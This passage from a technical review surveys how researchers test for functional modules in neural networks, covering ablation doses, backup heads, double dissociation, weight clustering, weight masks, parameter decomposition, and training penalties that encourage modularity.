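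Replacing neurons' activations with ordinary values can still produce an unnatural combination. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple proof using two neurons whose natural activations fill a disc of radius r. Taking the first neuron's value from the point (r, 0) and the second's from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is outside the disc, about 1.41r from its centre.

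Such a departure is harmless if it does not affect what later layers compute. It is harmful if it activates a pathway that natural inputs never use, because the network may then behave as the researcher predicted for a reason unrelated to its normal operation. According to *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026), Makelov and colleagues showed that overwriting a direction in activation space can succeed through such a dormant pathway, while Wu and colleagues disputed how common this is in practice.

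Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put the different replacements on one scale. They take pairs of statements, one true and one false, and record a component's activation on each. If m is the midpoint of the two activations and Δ is the activation on the other statement minus the activation on the current one, replacing the activation with v gives a dose of

λ = 2(m − v)/Δ.

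The dose is 1 for the intact network, 0 for a component that carries no signal about truth, and −1 for a full swap. Suppose a neuron's activation is 2 on the true statement and 6 on the false one. For the true statement, zero ablation gives a dose of 2, which doubles the neuron's signal instead of removing it. If the neuron's average over the whole dataset is 5, mean ablation gives a dose of −0.5, which partly reverses the signal, so these two standard ablation methods can push the network in opposite directions.

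### Backups and counterweights

Ablation can also make a part look unimportant when other parts make up for its loss. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied the same name-completion task in GPT-2 small and identified attention heads, called name movers, that copy the correct name to the output. Disabling all of these heads reduced the model's preference for the correct name by only 5%, because eight other heads copied the name instead. The researchers suspected that dropout during training had made the model robust to missing parts, which would fit the near-copies that Lange and colleagues found.

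*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) gives a way to measure how much the rest of a network compensates when an attention head is ablated. If a head contributes 0.5 to the score of the correct word, but ablating it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3.

Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, show that testing parts one at a time is not enough to identify backups, because a backup that is idle in the intact network can look the same as a part that does nothing. They therefore ablate each candidate twice, once in the intact model and once after removing the three main heads, and rank the candidates by how much their effect grows. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, this ranking scored 0.941 at identifying the eight known backups, while the best method that used only the intact model scored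 0.665. Removing other sets of three heads that did similar damage did not reveal the backups.

Ahmad and colleagues doubt that these parts are idle beforehand. In four language models, they varied the dose applied to the one or two neurons that contributed most to a true-or-false judgment, and measured the response of 81 later neurons and other directions. The contributions of 68 changed linearly with the dose, and 52 of these opposed the main neurons even in the intact model. The apparent repair may therefore be an opposing push that weakens when the signal it opposes disappears. On either account, ablating one part alone can understate what it does.

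### Double dissociation

Suppose that ablating group A cuts a network's accuracy on division from 90% to 50% and leaves addition untouched. Group A may do division, or division may be so fragile that almost any damage affects it first. If ablating group B then ruins addition and spares division, fragility cannot explain both results. Researchers therefore prefer to find both results, a pattern called a double dissociation.

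Comparing a group of parts with random parts is a weaker test of specialization than comparing it with parts chosen for other tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for the attention heads and MLP blocks that mattered most for each of six tasks in five language models. For five of the tasks, ablating these parts did more damage than ablating random sets of the same size and type. But ablating the parts chosen for one task harmed that task about as much as ablating the parts chosen for another, so the chosen parts were mostly important across tasks. The average difference in accuracy was 0.7 percentage points with one method of choosing parts and 5.4 with another.

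Sets of individual neurons were much more specific to their tasks. However, the neurons that recurred in at least half of a task's examples typically made up only about 4% of the set chosen for any one example, which is too few to describe how the model does the task in general.

Saha and colleagues directly tested whether upstream groups predict a double dissociation. They assigned neurons to two tasks according to how much of each neuron's variation came from each task. In recurrent networks whose neurons use softplus, a smooth function that does not level off for large inputs, 74% of neurons were specialized for one task, and ablating the two sets produced a clear double dissociation. In the tanh networks, 30% of neurons counted as specialized, but ablating them damaged performance on the other task so much that no double dissociation appeared. Searching for a better assignment of neurons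 raised the index only to 0.08.

Searching for directions that combine many neurons did separate the two tasks in these networks. But such searches need limits, because a flexible enough mapping can match any network to any algorithm, as Sutter and colleagues showed in work cited by *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*. Saha and colleagues allowed only linear transformations and restricted how far these could distort the space.

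They also separated content from style in image models and syntax from meaning in language models, but they tested these separations upstream, by checking which inputs had similar activations. They did not check whether ablating the content directions harms object recognition and spares style recognition.

A double dissociation is strong but not conclusive evidence. Béna and Goodman cite neuroscience work showing that such results can mislead when each is based on a single lesion.

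### Testing clusters from the weight graph

Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether clusters found from a network's weights have functions. They divided image classifiers into 16 clusters, or 32 for networks trained on ImageNet, using the spectral method that approximately minimizes the n-cut. They then split each cluster by layer and compared each piece with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer. For comparison, they clustered neurons by the correlation of their activations.

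A group of neurons can be measured for importance and coherence. Importance is the drop in test accuracy after setting all weights into and out of the group's neurons to zero. Coherence is how consistently the neurons relate to some feature of the input. One measure of coherence is the difference in accuracy drop between the classes most and least affected by this ablation. Another uses an image optimized to activate the whole group as strongly as possible. If a single image can activate all the neurons strongly, they probably detect related things.

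Hod and colleagues summarize the comparisons in two ways. The Fisher statistic is the average of −log p, where p is a piece's fractional rank among its random groups. It averages 0.98 if clusters are no better than random groups, and rises when unusually many pieces rank near the top. The effect measure, which describes the typical piece, is the average of 2x/(x + μ), where x is the piece's score and μ is the mean score of its random groups. A value above 1 favours the clusters. The table gives the results for clusters found from the weights of the whole network.

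| Network and data | Importance: Fisher statistic | Importance: effect | Class gap: effect | Image excitation: effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLP, MNIST | 2.13 | 1.12 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Small convolutional network, MNIST | 1.29 | 0.84 | 0.53 | 1.00 |
| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 1.50 | 0.68 | 0.41 | 0.87 |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 2.54 | 1.21 | 0.79 | 1.04 |
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 1.42 | 0.93 | 0.96 | not measured |

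In every network, more clusters ranked near the top for importance than chance predicts, but the typical cluster was more important than a random group only in the MLP and VGG-16. For a single group, an effect of 1.21 would mean about one and a half times the accuracy loss of a random group, and 0.68 would mean about half. So in the VGG trained on CIFAR-10, a few clusters mattered a lot and most mattered less than random groups.

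The clusters did not specialize in particular classes either. In all five networks, the gap between the most and least affected classes was smaller for the typical cluster than for random groups. This was true even in VGG-16, where ablating clusters reduced accuracy more than ablating random groups did.

Clustering neurons by their activations gave no consistent advantage. In the VGG trained on CIFAR-10, a single image could excite the resulting groups much more strongly than random groups, with an effect of 1.33, but the effect for importance was only 0.93. This fits the split that Lange and colleagues found, since neurons that respond alike are easy to excite together but need not matter together.

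Clusters may also be important only because they collect redundant neurons. To test this, Hod and colleagues trained VGGs without dropout or a weight penalty, which should reduce redundancy. The effect for importance rose from 0.68 to 1.03, so redundancy is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The value of 1.03 also means that the typical cluster in these networks was only about as important as a random group.

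The best evidence that the clusters have meaningful functions comes from MLPs trained on the "diff" pictures, in which the network adds two digits shown side by side. Almost all the first-layer clusters responded mainly to one side of the picture, and more clearly than random groups did. This task has two obvious parts, which are already separate in the input.

*Graphical Clusterability and Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks* (Casper, Hod and colleagues, 2022) concludes that image classifiers are often highly clusterable and locally specialized. The 2021 figures support this for some clusters in each network, but not for the typical cluster. They include no double dissociation between clusters, and the class gaps, which come closest to testing for one, favour the random groups.

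Reducing the interaction between clusters does not seem to be enough to make them specialize by task. In *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues trained networks to form clusters that interact as little as possible. Each task then needed a smaller set of parts, but the clusters did not become more specialized. Clustering by weights is therefore a way to choose which groups to ablate first that takes little compute, but it is a poor guide to what the ablation will break.

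## Subnetworks that serve one task

Csordás, van Steenkiste and Schmidhuber (2020), in *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, chose a task, such as adding two numbers, and searched a trained network for the weights required for it. Clustering works in the opposite order, first grouping neurons and then looking for what each group does. The weights found for a task form a subnetwork, and the list of zeros and ones that selects them is a weight mask.

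They searched among weights because two jobs can use the same neurons but different weights. They see the weights as doing the computing and the neurons as more like wires. For example, in an LSTM, a recurrent network with gates that control what it stores, a gate can be controlled by the current input or by the network's stored state. Both act on the same gate neurons but through separate weights, so a method that groups neurons cannot tell them apart.

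### How to learn a mask

Csordás and colleagues first train the network on the whole task and freeze its weights. They then give each weight an adjustable number l and keep the weight with probability σ(l) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˡ), which starts at 0.9 for every weight.

At each training step, the method draws a random mask. For each weight it takes two random numbers between 0 and 1, U₁ and U₂, and computes

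s = σ(l − log(log U₁ / log U₂)).

The mask keeps the weight if s is above 0.5. This procedure, called Gumbel-sigmoid sampling, keeps a weight with probability σ(l). Because s changes smoothly with l, l can be trained by gradient descent.

The step from s to zero or one has no useful gradient, so the method runs the network with the binary value but computes the adjustments as if the value were s, a technique called a straight-through gradient. Training minimizes the network's error on the chosen subtask plus a penalty, α times the sum of all the l values. The penalty pushes every l down, so a weight survives only if the subtask needs it. After training, the mask keeps the weights whose probability is above 0.5.

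The mask has to be binary because intermediate values could rescale the weights and so change the function the network computes. If the penalty strength α is too small, the mask keeps weights the subtask doesn't need, and two subtasks seem to share more than they do. If α is too large, the mask drops weights the subtask needs. Csordás and colleagues set α by training a mask on the full task. They raised α until performance began to fall, then lowered it until the masked network performed adequately, for example above 95% of the original performance.

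They then test both the mask and its inverse on every subtask. The inverse keeps only the weights that the mask removed. If the mask for subtask A contains weights that only A needs, the masked network should do A and fail at B, and the inverse should fail at A and do B. The inverse ablates the mask's weights, so this result for both subtasks' masks is a double dissociation. The test can be inconclusive if A and B share weights, because the inverse lacks those weights too and may fail at both subtasks.

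### Specialization, reuse and overlap

Csordás and colleagues look for specialization, where a network uses different weights for different functions, and reuse, where it uses the same weights whenever it needs the same function. For example, a network with reuse would have one multiplier for the products in both a × b and (c + d) × e. That multiplier would learn from all the multiplication data and could handle a wider range of numbers.

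Two scores measure how much two masks overlap. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of weights in both masks divided by the number in at least one. Intersection over minimum (IoMin) is the number in both divided by the size of the smaller mask. Suppose one mask keeps 100 weights, another keeps 380, and they share 90. The IoU is 90/390, or 0.23, which suggests mostly separate subnetworks. The IoMin is 90/100, or 0.9, because the smaller subnetwork lies almost entirely inside the larger one. The highest possible IoU for masks of these sizes is 100/380, or 0.26.

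It is hard to say how much overlap a well-organized network should have. Csordás and colleagues therefore rely mainly on how accuracy changes when they apply the masks.

### Two tests with arithmetic

In their test of specialization, a network had to add or multiply two two-digit numbers modulo 100, with an extra input indicating which operation to perform. Both operations used the same input and output neurons. In their test of reuse, the network had to compute a + b and c + d, and each sum had its own input and output neurons.

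Each mask scored 100% on its own subtask and at most 3% on the other. The table shows the accuracy after the researchers removed the weights in a mask. Each cell gives the percentage for the first subtask, then the second.

| Network | Subtasks | Without the first subtask's weights | Without the second subtask's weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward | Addition, multiplication | 13, 69 | 20, 17 |
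| LSTM | Addition, multiplication | 2, 6 | 1, 2 |
| Feedforward | a + b, c + d | 20, 94 | 92, 21 |
| LSTM | a + b, c + d | 2, 100 | 99, 2 |

Addition and multiplication were only partly separate. Their masks overlapped more in the input and output layers than in the hidden layers, and multiplication used 3.8 times as many weights as addition, which by itself limits the IoU to about 0.26. Removing the multiplication weights ruined both operations in both networks. Removing the addition weights left much of the multiplication performance intact in the feedforward network, but not in the LSTM. With the wrong mask, the feedforward network performed the mask's operation regardless of the instruction, while the LSTM tended to give answers that were neither the sum nor the product.

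The two sums gave a much cleaner double dissociation, although they are the same operation. The networks had learned addition twice, in separate sets of weights. So a double dissociation shows that two parts are separate, but not that they perform different operations.

Some of this separation is built in, because removing the weights for a + b also cuts off that sum's inputs and outputs. Csordás and colleagues therefore repeated the test on the hidden layers alone, keeping all the input and output connections that either sum needs. In the LSTM, removing the hidden weights for a + b left 16% accuracy on that sum and 97% on the other. In the feedforward network, accuracy was 7% and 62%, so the hidden weights for the two sums were also separate, though less cleanly.

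They also checked that the method can detect reuse. They replaced one sum's input and output weights with the other's, so the hidden layers received no information about which sum was being computed. The two masks then overlapped almost perfectly in the hidden layers.

These results suggest that sharing depends more on where the inputs and outputs are than on which operation the network performs. Csordás and colleagues suspect that routing is the obstacle. To reuse one adder, a network has to bring both pairs of numbers to the same place in the same format, but the weights that move the numbers also transform them.

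### Digits, commands and pictures

Csordás and colleagues made reuse easier in a test with handwritten digits. They created several versions of the task, each with the pixels scrambled in a different fixed order, and trained one network on the versions in turn. In this experiment they trained the weights and masks together and froze the weights that each version used. They also gave each version a new first layer, which could learn to undo the scrambling so that all the later layers could stay the same. Even so, the versions shared less than 20% of their weights until the network began to run out of free ones. Sharing rose when each new mask started with a 0.88 probability of including a weight already in use and a 0.27 probability of including an unused one. But biasing the masks this way requires the researcher to know in advance which weights are worth reusing.

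SCAN is a dataset of commands such as "jump twice", which a network has to translate into a sequence of moves. Csordás and colleagues trained an LSTM and a transformer on the full range of commands, then trained masks on a subset that contained "jump" but no combination of it with other words. The masked networks did much worse on the combinations, and in the LSTM the mask had removed almost half of the weights leading to the output for the jump move. Networks with masks trained on easy problems in algebra, calculus and other school mathematics also did worse on hard problems that follow the same rules.

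Csordás and colleagues conclude that the networks had stored patterns for particular combinations instead of general rules. The evidence falls slightly short of this conclusion, because the penalty removes every weight not needed for the subset. A network could have a general rule for "twice" and still need extra weights to apply it to "jump".

"Are Neural Nets Modular?" tested image classifiers by training a weight mask on all ten classes of CIFAR-10, then training another with one class left out. The output layer's mask stayed the same. In a small convolutional network, accuracy on the missing class fell by 40 to 60%. In ResNet-110, a much deeper network, the drop reached almost 100%. The other classes lost little accuracy. When the missing class was airplanes, the network tended to call them birds or ships, which also appear against blue backgrounds.

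The mask results contrast with the clusters that Hod and colleagues found from the weight graph, which were less specific to classes than random groups. Both findings can hold if the weights for a class are scattered through the network instead of forming a strongly connected group. The masks may also make the weights look more specific to a class than they are. When the training data has no airplanes, a mask gains accuracy by removing any weight that makes the network mistake something else for an airplane, which can also lower the network's accuracy on airplanes.

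### Recurrent networks that perform many tasks

Some networks do reuse neurons across tasks. Yang and colleagues trained one recurrent network on 20 short cognitive tasks and found that silencing a cluster of its neurons harmed the tasks that had some computation in common and left the others unaffected. Driscoll, Shenoy and Sussillo (2024) set out to explain this work in *Flexible multitask computation in recurrent networks utilizes shared dynamical motifs*.

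Driscoll and colleagues trained networks on 15 such tasks. In one, the network receives a direction, stores it during a delay and then responds in that direction, while in another it responds in the opposite direction. They divided each task into periods, such as stimulus, memory and response, measured how much each neuron's activity varied across stimuli in each period, and clustered neurons with similar patterns of variation across periods.

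Driscoll and colleagues also looked for fixed points, patterns of activity that stay the same as long as the input does. Tasks that require memory of a direction used the same ring of fixed points, with one place on the ring for each direction. They call a reusable structure like this a dynamical motif. To check that two tasks shared a ring, they gradually changed the instruction input from one task's value to the other's. The ring shifted smoothly and never broke up.

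Zero-ablating one cluster harmed only the tasks with a delayed response. The network could still store the direction, but the ring no longer rotated to a position where the output neurons could read that direction. Ablating the cluster for responding in the opposite direction barely changed activity in tasks with an ordinary response. These clusters are functional modules that are both specialized and reused, since each performs a single step in several tasks.

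The network could also recombine the steps. Driscoll and colleagues trained a network on two tasks that together included a delayed response and a response in the opposite direction. They then taught it a task that required both, changing only the weights from the new instruction input. It learned about as quickly as a network trained on all 14 other tasks. Networks that had never learned to respond in the opposite direction learned the new task more slowly and less reliably.

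Networks nearly ten times larger, trained without noise, still shared motifs, so a shortage of neurons does not explain the reuse. A more likely reason is that all the tasks used the same input and output neurons and the network performed them one at a time, which is the condition under which Csordás and colleagues would expect sharing. The researchers had also chosen tasks made of common steps. Networks separate tasks whose steps differ. *A neural circuit framework for economic choice* describes 20 networks trained on five kinds of choice. Four kinds produced largely overlapping patterns of activity. The fifth, which presented the options one after another and so required memory, produced an almost entirely separate pattern.

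The clusters matched individual neurons only in networks whose activations cannot be negative. In tanh networks, Driscoll and colleagues found similar groupings spread across combinations of neurons, consistent with Saha and colleagues' results on directions in activation space.

Image networks can also separate two tasks without being designed to. In *Brain-like functional specialization emerges spontaneously in deep neural networks*, Dobs, Martinez and colleagues (2022) found that networks trained only on objects recognize faces poorly, and networks trained only on faces recognize objects poorly. Networks trained on both developed separate systems for the two. The early steps use general visual processing and the final stages are dedicated to faces, according to the MIT News article *An optimized solution for face recognition*. Networks trained on objects together with food or cars separated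 the tasks less, according to a talk abstract about the work on the seminar site World Wide.

Song, Baek and colleagues (2020), in *Face-selective neurons arise spontaneously in untrained deep neural networks*, found face-selective neurons in an image network whose weights they had randomly shuffled. Finding such neurons in a trained network would therefore not be enough to establish that it has a subnetwork for processing faces.

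### Whether a mask reveals a module

A mask search is itself a kind of training, so by deleting the right weights it can build a subnetwork that the full network never uses as a unit. Csordás and colleagues cite work by Zhou and colleagues, who trained masks on networks with random, untrained weights and obtained subnetworks that performed far better than chance, especially on simple tasks such as reading digits.

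*Multi-Prize Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2021) gives a proof of why this is possible. Take a hidden layer of k neurons whose weights are randomly +1 or −1, apart from a common scale. If

k ≥ 16/ε + 16 log(2/δ),

then with probability at least 1 − δ some mask makes the layer imitate a single connection of any chosen strength between −1 and 1, with an error of at most ε. For ε and δ of 0.01, about 1,700 neurons are enough. Many such pieces together can approximate a whole trained network. But 1,700 neurons for one connection is a lot, so the result doesn't mean that a random network of ordinary size contains a subnetwork for every task.

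Béna and Goodman used masks to measure specialization, counting how many of the weights kept for a digit lay in each of their network's two groups. They confirmed that masks perform substantially better on trained networks than on random ones. However, a mask that performs well may still combine weights that do not normally work together.

Csordás and colleagues tested whether the mask changed the computation by masking only the early layers or only the late layers of a network. If it had, the masked half would send signals that the other half could not use. Accuracy fell only slightly in almost every case. The exception was a large feedforward network for the two sums, with its early layers masked. A smaller version of that network did not have this problem. They suspect that the large network had several parallel pathways and that the mask cut some of them in half.

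Another result supports this suspicion. When the hidden-layer weights for one sum were removed from the networks for the two sums, but the input and output layers were left unmasked, the remaining weights still computed both sums with about 90% accuracy. The hidden layers therefore seem to contain several subnetworks that can each perform the same task. Finding one of them with a mask shows that its weights are sufficient for the task, but not that the network needs them.

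In the most informative control, Lepori, Serre and Pavlick (2023, *Break It Down*) trained networks to pick the odd one out of four pictures, where the other three follow a rule with two conditions, for example that one shape is inside another and touches it. They then learned a separate mask to pick out a subnetwork for each condition. If the network handles the conditions separately, the subnetwork for "inside" should do better when the odd picture breaks the "inside" condition than when it breaks the "touching" condition. With that subnetwork removed, the rest of the network should do better on "touching" than on "inside". They found this pattern in many image and language models, though some conditions had no clear subnetwork.

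They then learned masks on randomly initialized networks, which also produced subnetworks that handled one condition and not the other. In the image network ResNet-50, the performance of the subnetworks did not differ significantly between trained and random networks, at the 5% level, for any of the six conditions in its three rules. When the researchers removed the subnetworks from random ResNet-50s, accuracy fell to chance on both conditions. In trained ResNet-50s, the result of removal differed significantly from this for three of the six conditions. In the language model BERT-Small, trained and random networks differed significantly after removal for all four conditions.

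The ablations by Lepori and colleagues are good evidence of functional modules in some trained networks. Finding a subnetwork that performs a task is much weaker evidence. Repeated searches can also find different subnetworks. Three searches for the "inside" subnetwork in the same ResNet-50 kept 64,000, 103,000 and 138,000 of the 19.4 million weights available. Csordás and colleagues found more stable masks for pairs of image classes, with an average intersection over union of 93% between repeated searches.

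Different masks can select subnetworks that perform the same computation. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, 2026) studied circuits, which are subgraphs of a model's components and connections that account for one behaviour. The paper extracted 75 circuits from five language models, all for copying sequences of words, with separate searches for common and rare words. The circuits looked specialized by word frequency, but a circuit found for one frequency range mostly worked for the others, and the part shared by most ranges accounted for almost all of the performance. Repeated searches within one range also gave different circuits. A low IoU can therefore mean that the search picked a different but equivalent subnetwork, and ruling this out requires testing each mask on the other's task.

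As with ablations, a comparison with random parts is a weak test of specialization. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024), a circuit with 0.4% of a model's nodes reproduced the model's behaviour on the name-completion task better than at least 80% of random circuits, even when the random circuits had around 60% of the nodes. This result is unlikely to be due to chance.

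### Dividing the weights themselves

A binary mask has to keep or remove each weight as a whole, although two functions may each use part of it. The four-neuron network used earlier to explain the n-cut shows how. Its weights form a table that is the sum of two simpler tables:

[3 1; 1 3] = [2 2; 2 2] + [1 −1; −1 1].

The second table contributes nothing when the inputs are equal, and the first contributes nothing when one input is the negative of the other. The network thus has two distinct mechanisms, but both use all four weights, so no mask of zeros and ones can separate them.

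Parameter decomposition looks for sums of this kind. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025) introduced the idea in a form that picked out, for each input, the parts that contributed most to the output. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) is one of several recent works on it. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues applied a newer version to a complete language model with four layers and 67 million parameters in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026). They split each weight matrix into many simple tables like the two above and trained these parts so that they add up to the original weights and as few as possible matter for any one input. Removing any combination of the remaining parts, wholly or partly, should also leave the model's output unchanged.

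The last condition deals with the main weakness of masks, because a subnetwork that works only when one particular set of other weights is missing would fail it. An earlier version of the method tested random combinations, but Bushnaq and colleagues search for the combinations that do the most damage. The method also doesn't need a list of subtasks, which Csordás and Lepori both had to supply.

Many of the resulting parts had a recognizable role, and in the attention layers a part typically spanned several heads. Bushnaq and colleagues also edited some parts by hand, which changed the model's predictions of emotions as intended. The method assumes some modularity, namely that a network does not use all its mechanisms equally on every input. Its parts are also much smaller than a module for a whole task. Bushnaq and colleagues developed a way to group them into larger components but seldom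 used it, because the small parts were usually easy to interpret on their own.

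## Training conditions that produce modules

How modular a network becomes depends partly on its training. Dropout and pruning, for example, made the clusters in Filan and colleagues' image classifiers more distinct. Researchers can change one training condition at a time to find out what causes modules, and whether a given module results more from the task or from the training pressure they applied.

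### Changing goals and costly connections

The oldest experiments used simulated evolution, which randomly mutates a population of networks and keeps the ones that perform best. Networks evolved for a single fixed goal are typically not modular. *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (Kashtan and Alon, 2005) repeatedly switched between goals that combined the same subgoals in different ways, and modular networks evolved.

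Two such goals might be "x differs from y, and z differs from w" and "x differs from y, or z differs from w". A network with a separate part for each comparison can adapt to the switch by changing only the part that combines the results, whereas a network that mixes the comparisons has to change in many places. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009), in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*, studied the effect in a model simple enough to solve exactly. They also used the model to suggest why evolution can be much faster when goals vary in this way than when the goal stays constant.

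In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) kept the goal fixed and penalised connections. Their networks had to detect objects on the left and right sides of an eight-pixel image and combine the two answers. Selection for performance alone produced non-modular networks that adapted slowly to new environments, according to the review *Evolutionary robotics as a modelling tool in evolutionary biology*. When selection also favoured fewer connections, the networks became modular. A network can process the two sides separately until the last step, so it can lose the earlier connections between them without losing accuracy.

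*The evolutionary origins of hierarchy* (2015) reports that connection costs also produced modules made of smaller modules. Without these costs, networks did not become hierarchical, even on hierarchical tasks.

Neither pressure is strictly necessary. Friedlander, Mayo and colleagues (2013), in *Mutation Rules and the Evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems*, found that modularity also depends on the kind of mutation. Mutations that multiply connections by random numbers readily produced modular networks, while mutations that add random numbers did so only in special situations. Multiplication tends to leave near-zero connections near zero.

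### Penalties on long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, brought connection costs to networks trained by gradient descent. They place each neuron at a point in space, with the layers stacked one above another, and add a penalty to the training loss:

λ Σ d_ij |w_ij|.

Here w_ij is the weight between two neurons, d_ij is the distance between them, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If all distances were equal, this would be an ordinary L1 penalty. Because they differ, a long connection has to reduce the error more than a short one to remain in the network.

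Gradient descent can shrink weights but cannot move neurons. Suppose the four-neuron network again has a1 directly above b1 and a2 directly above b2, with neighbours one unit apart, but the weights of 3 now run diagonally, from a1 to b2 and from a2 to b1, and the weights of 1 run straight down. The diagonals have length √2, so the penalty is λ(2 × 1 + 2 × 3√2), or about 10.5λ. If b1 and b2 swap places and keep their weights, the strong connections become the short ones and the penalty falls to about 8.8λ, while the network still computes the same function. Without the swap, training would have to shrink the strong weights and grow others in their place, and the network would perform worse along the way.

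Liu, Gan and Tegmark swap neurons during training. Searching for good swaps takes a lot of computation, so they do it only periodically, as Golechha and colleagues note. A swap does not change the n-cut, because the n-cut does not depend on neuron positions. The structure changes afterwards, as the penalty falls more heavily on the weights of connections that are still long.

In *Growing Brains*, Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) applied the method to a recurrent network learning a set of cognitive tasks. Ordinary networks of this kind have groups of neurons that are active in the same subtasks but are not especially strongly connected to each other. Under the distance penalty, neurons with similar functions also became neighbours and connected to each other, so the penalty seems to have turned an existing grouping by activity into a grouping by wiring. The method also balanced performance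 and sparsity better than an L1 penalty or no penalty. Researchers have since trained reinforcement-learning policies for gridworlds with a distance penalty too.

### Five arithmetic rules in one network

Shi, Ouyang and Qian (2026), in *Sparsity-Driven Emergence of Functional Modularity in Multitask Neural Networks*, tested a sparsity penalty that does not use distances. They trained MLPs with three hidden layers of 300 neurons to apply five rules to two seven-bit inputs, a and b: a + b, ab, a², b² and a(a + b). The rules share the hidden layers, but each has its own block of outputs. The penalty is the average of |w|^γ within each weight matrix, summed over the matrices and multiplied by a strength l. It is an L1 penalty when γ = 1 and an L2 penalty when γ = 2.

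After training, they removed the weights one at a time and measured the mean squared change in each rule's outputs. A rule's subnetwork is the quarter of the weights in each matrix whose removal changed that rule's outputs most, excluding any with practically no effect.

A subnetwork for one rule kept much of the full network's accuracy on that rule and did worse on the others. Some of this difference is guaranteed whatever the hidden layers do. Output weights that feed another rule's block cannot affect the chosen rule, so the procedure always removes them, and the other rule loses its outputs.

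The modularity score M is better evidence, because Shi and colleagues calculated it separately for each of the three weight matrices that lead into the hidden layers. Let p_r be the share of a weight's importance that belongs to rule r, counting only rules whose subnetwork includes the weight. The weight's concentration is

z = (Σ p_r² − 1/5) / (1 − 1/5).

The value of z is 1 for a weight that matters for only one rule, 0.375 for a weight that matters equally for two, and 0 for a weight that matters equally for all five. M is the average of z over the weights, with important weights counting for more. It measures the functional specialization of individual weights but not how they connect, so a network with a high M may not have a low n-cut.

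After 5,000 epochs (passes through the training data) without a penalty, the median M over 30 runs was 0.278 in the first matrix, 0.375 in the second and 0.277 in the third. With an L1 penalty of strength 1, the second and third reached 0.440 and 0.481. At strength 5, the third matrix's median rose from 0.516 at epoch 1,000 to 0.883 at epoch 5,000. Raising the strength to 10 did not increase it further; the final median was 0.874. The second matrix levelled off at intermediate values, and the first stayed comparatively unspecialized.

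The early layers probably stay shared because every rule starts from the same two inputs. Shi and colleagues prove that in a simplified linear model, an L1 penalty selects exactly the features each task needs if those features are not too strongly correlated with the unneeded ones and the signal is strong enough. They suggest that later layers come closer to meeting these conditions. The separate output blocks may also make later layers more specialized. If the penalty removes most output weights, many neurons in the last hidden layer will feed only one rule, so every weight into those neurons will be specific to that rule.

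The form of the penalty also mattered. At strength 5, penalties with γ = 0.5 and γ = 1 (L1) gave small subnetworks that kept their accuracy. The L2 penalty gave much larger and less accurate ones, and a lower M in the deeper matrices. An L1 penalty pushes a weight towards zero with the same force whatever its size, while the push from an L2 penalty fades as the weight shrinks. An L2 penalty also favours duplication. If two weights of 1 replace a single weight of 2, the L2 penalty falls from 4 to 2, the L1 penalty stays at 2, and the penalty with γ = 0.5 rises from 1.41 to 2.

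Shi and colleagues found task-specific subnetworks in a small transformer and in MLPs that learned logical rules or arithmetic on pictures of digits, but the specialization was sometimes modest. When they weighted the rule ab or a(a + b) five times as heavily in training, accuracy rose on all five rules, but the share of full accuracy that a subnetwork kept was only about 0.16 to 0.19 higher on its own rule than on the others. This gap somewhat understates the specialization, because accuracy is counted bit by bit and a block with no useful input still gets some bits right.

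They also reused the subnetworks as components. To compute a(a + b), they ran the addition subnetwork, rounded its outputs to bits, and fed these to the multiplication subnetwork together with a. At penalty strengths 5 and 10, this combination matched or exceeded the full network's accuracy on that rule, as did a second combination that computed a² + ab. Both also worked without a penalty, though with much larger subnetworks. The researchers did the routing between subnetworks themselves. Csordás and colleagues suspect that difficulty with routing keeps networks from reusing their own parts.

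### Noise that grows with activity

Noise can also separate computations. In *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, Qian, Liang and Fiete trained networks with three hidden layers of 32 neurons to compute four unrelated functions, each of a different input. A modular solution has four separate channels, but far more solutions mix the inputs in the early layers and unmix them later.

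Researchers added random noise to each neuron's activation h during training, with a variance proportional to |h|^α. When α was 0, the noise had the same variance for every neuron and the network did not become modular. Four clear channels appeared both when α was 1, which resembles the variability of real neurons, and when α was 2.

In a network with one hidden layer, the noise raises the expected squared error by

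σ² Σ w_ij² |h_j|^α,

where σ is the strength of the noise, h_j is the activation of hidden neuron j, and w_ij is its weight to output i. For α = 0, this is an L2 penalty on the output weights, which does not discourage mixing. Suppose two hidden neurons carry signals u and v to separate outputs through weights of 1, so that the squared weights add up to 2. If the neurons carry (u + v)/√2 and (u − v)/√2 instead, each output needs both neurons, through weights of size 1/√2. The four squared weights still add up to 2.

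When α is above 0, the penalty on a weight depends on the activity of the neuron it comes from. Qian and colleagues found that this leads neurons to respond to particular inputs, which reduces total activity. The effect occurs only in nonlinear networks. A linear network with α = 2 kept dense, mixed connections, which fits the example, where both arrangements have a penalty of u² + v².

Stronger noise produced clearer channels but increased test error. The number of training examples needed also grows exponentially with the number of separate functions, so noise does not help a network find the parts of a task from little data.

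### Rewarding separation directly

Golechha and colleagues directly reward networks for separating into groups. They divide the neurons on both sides of a weight matrix into k groups and calculate the share of the total squared weight that connects matching groups. This score, C, is about 1/k for random weights. An ordinary convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 had a C of 0.6 for two groups, compared with 0.5 by chance. Results for the language model Pythia-70m were similar. They conclude that ordinary training leaves the groups highly enmeshed. This fits the n-cuts that Filan and colleagues measured, which were often better than chance but far from a clean division.

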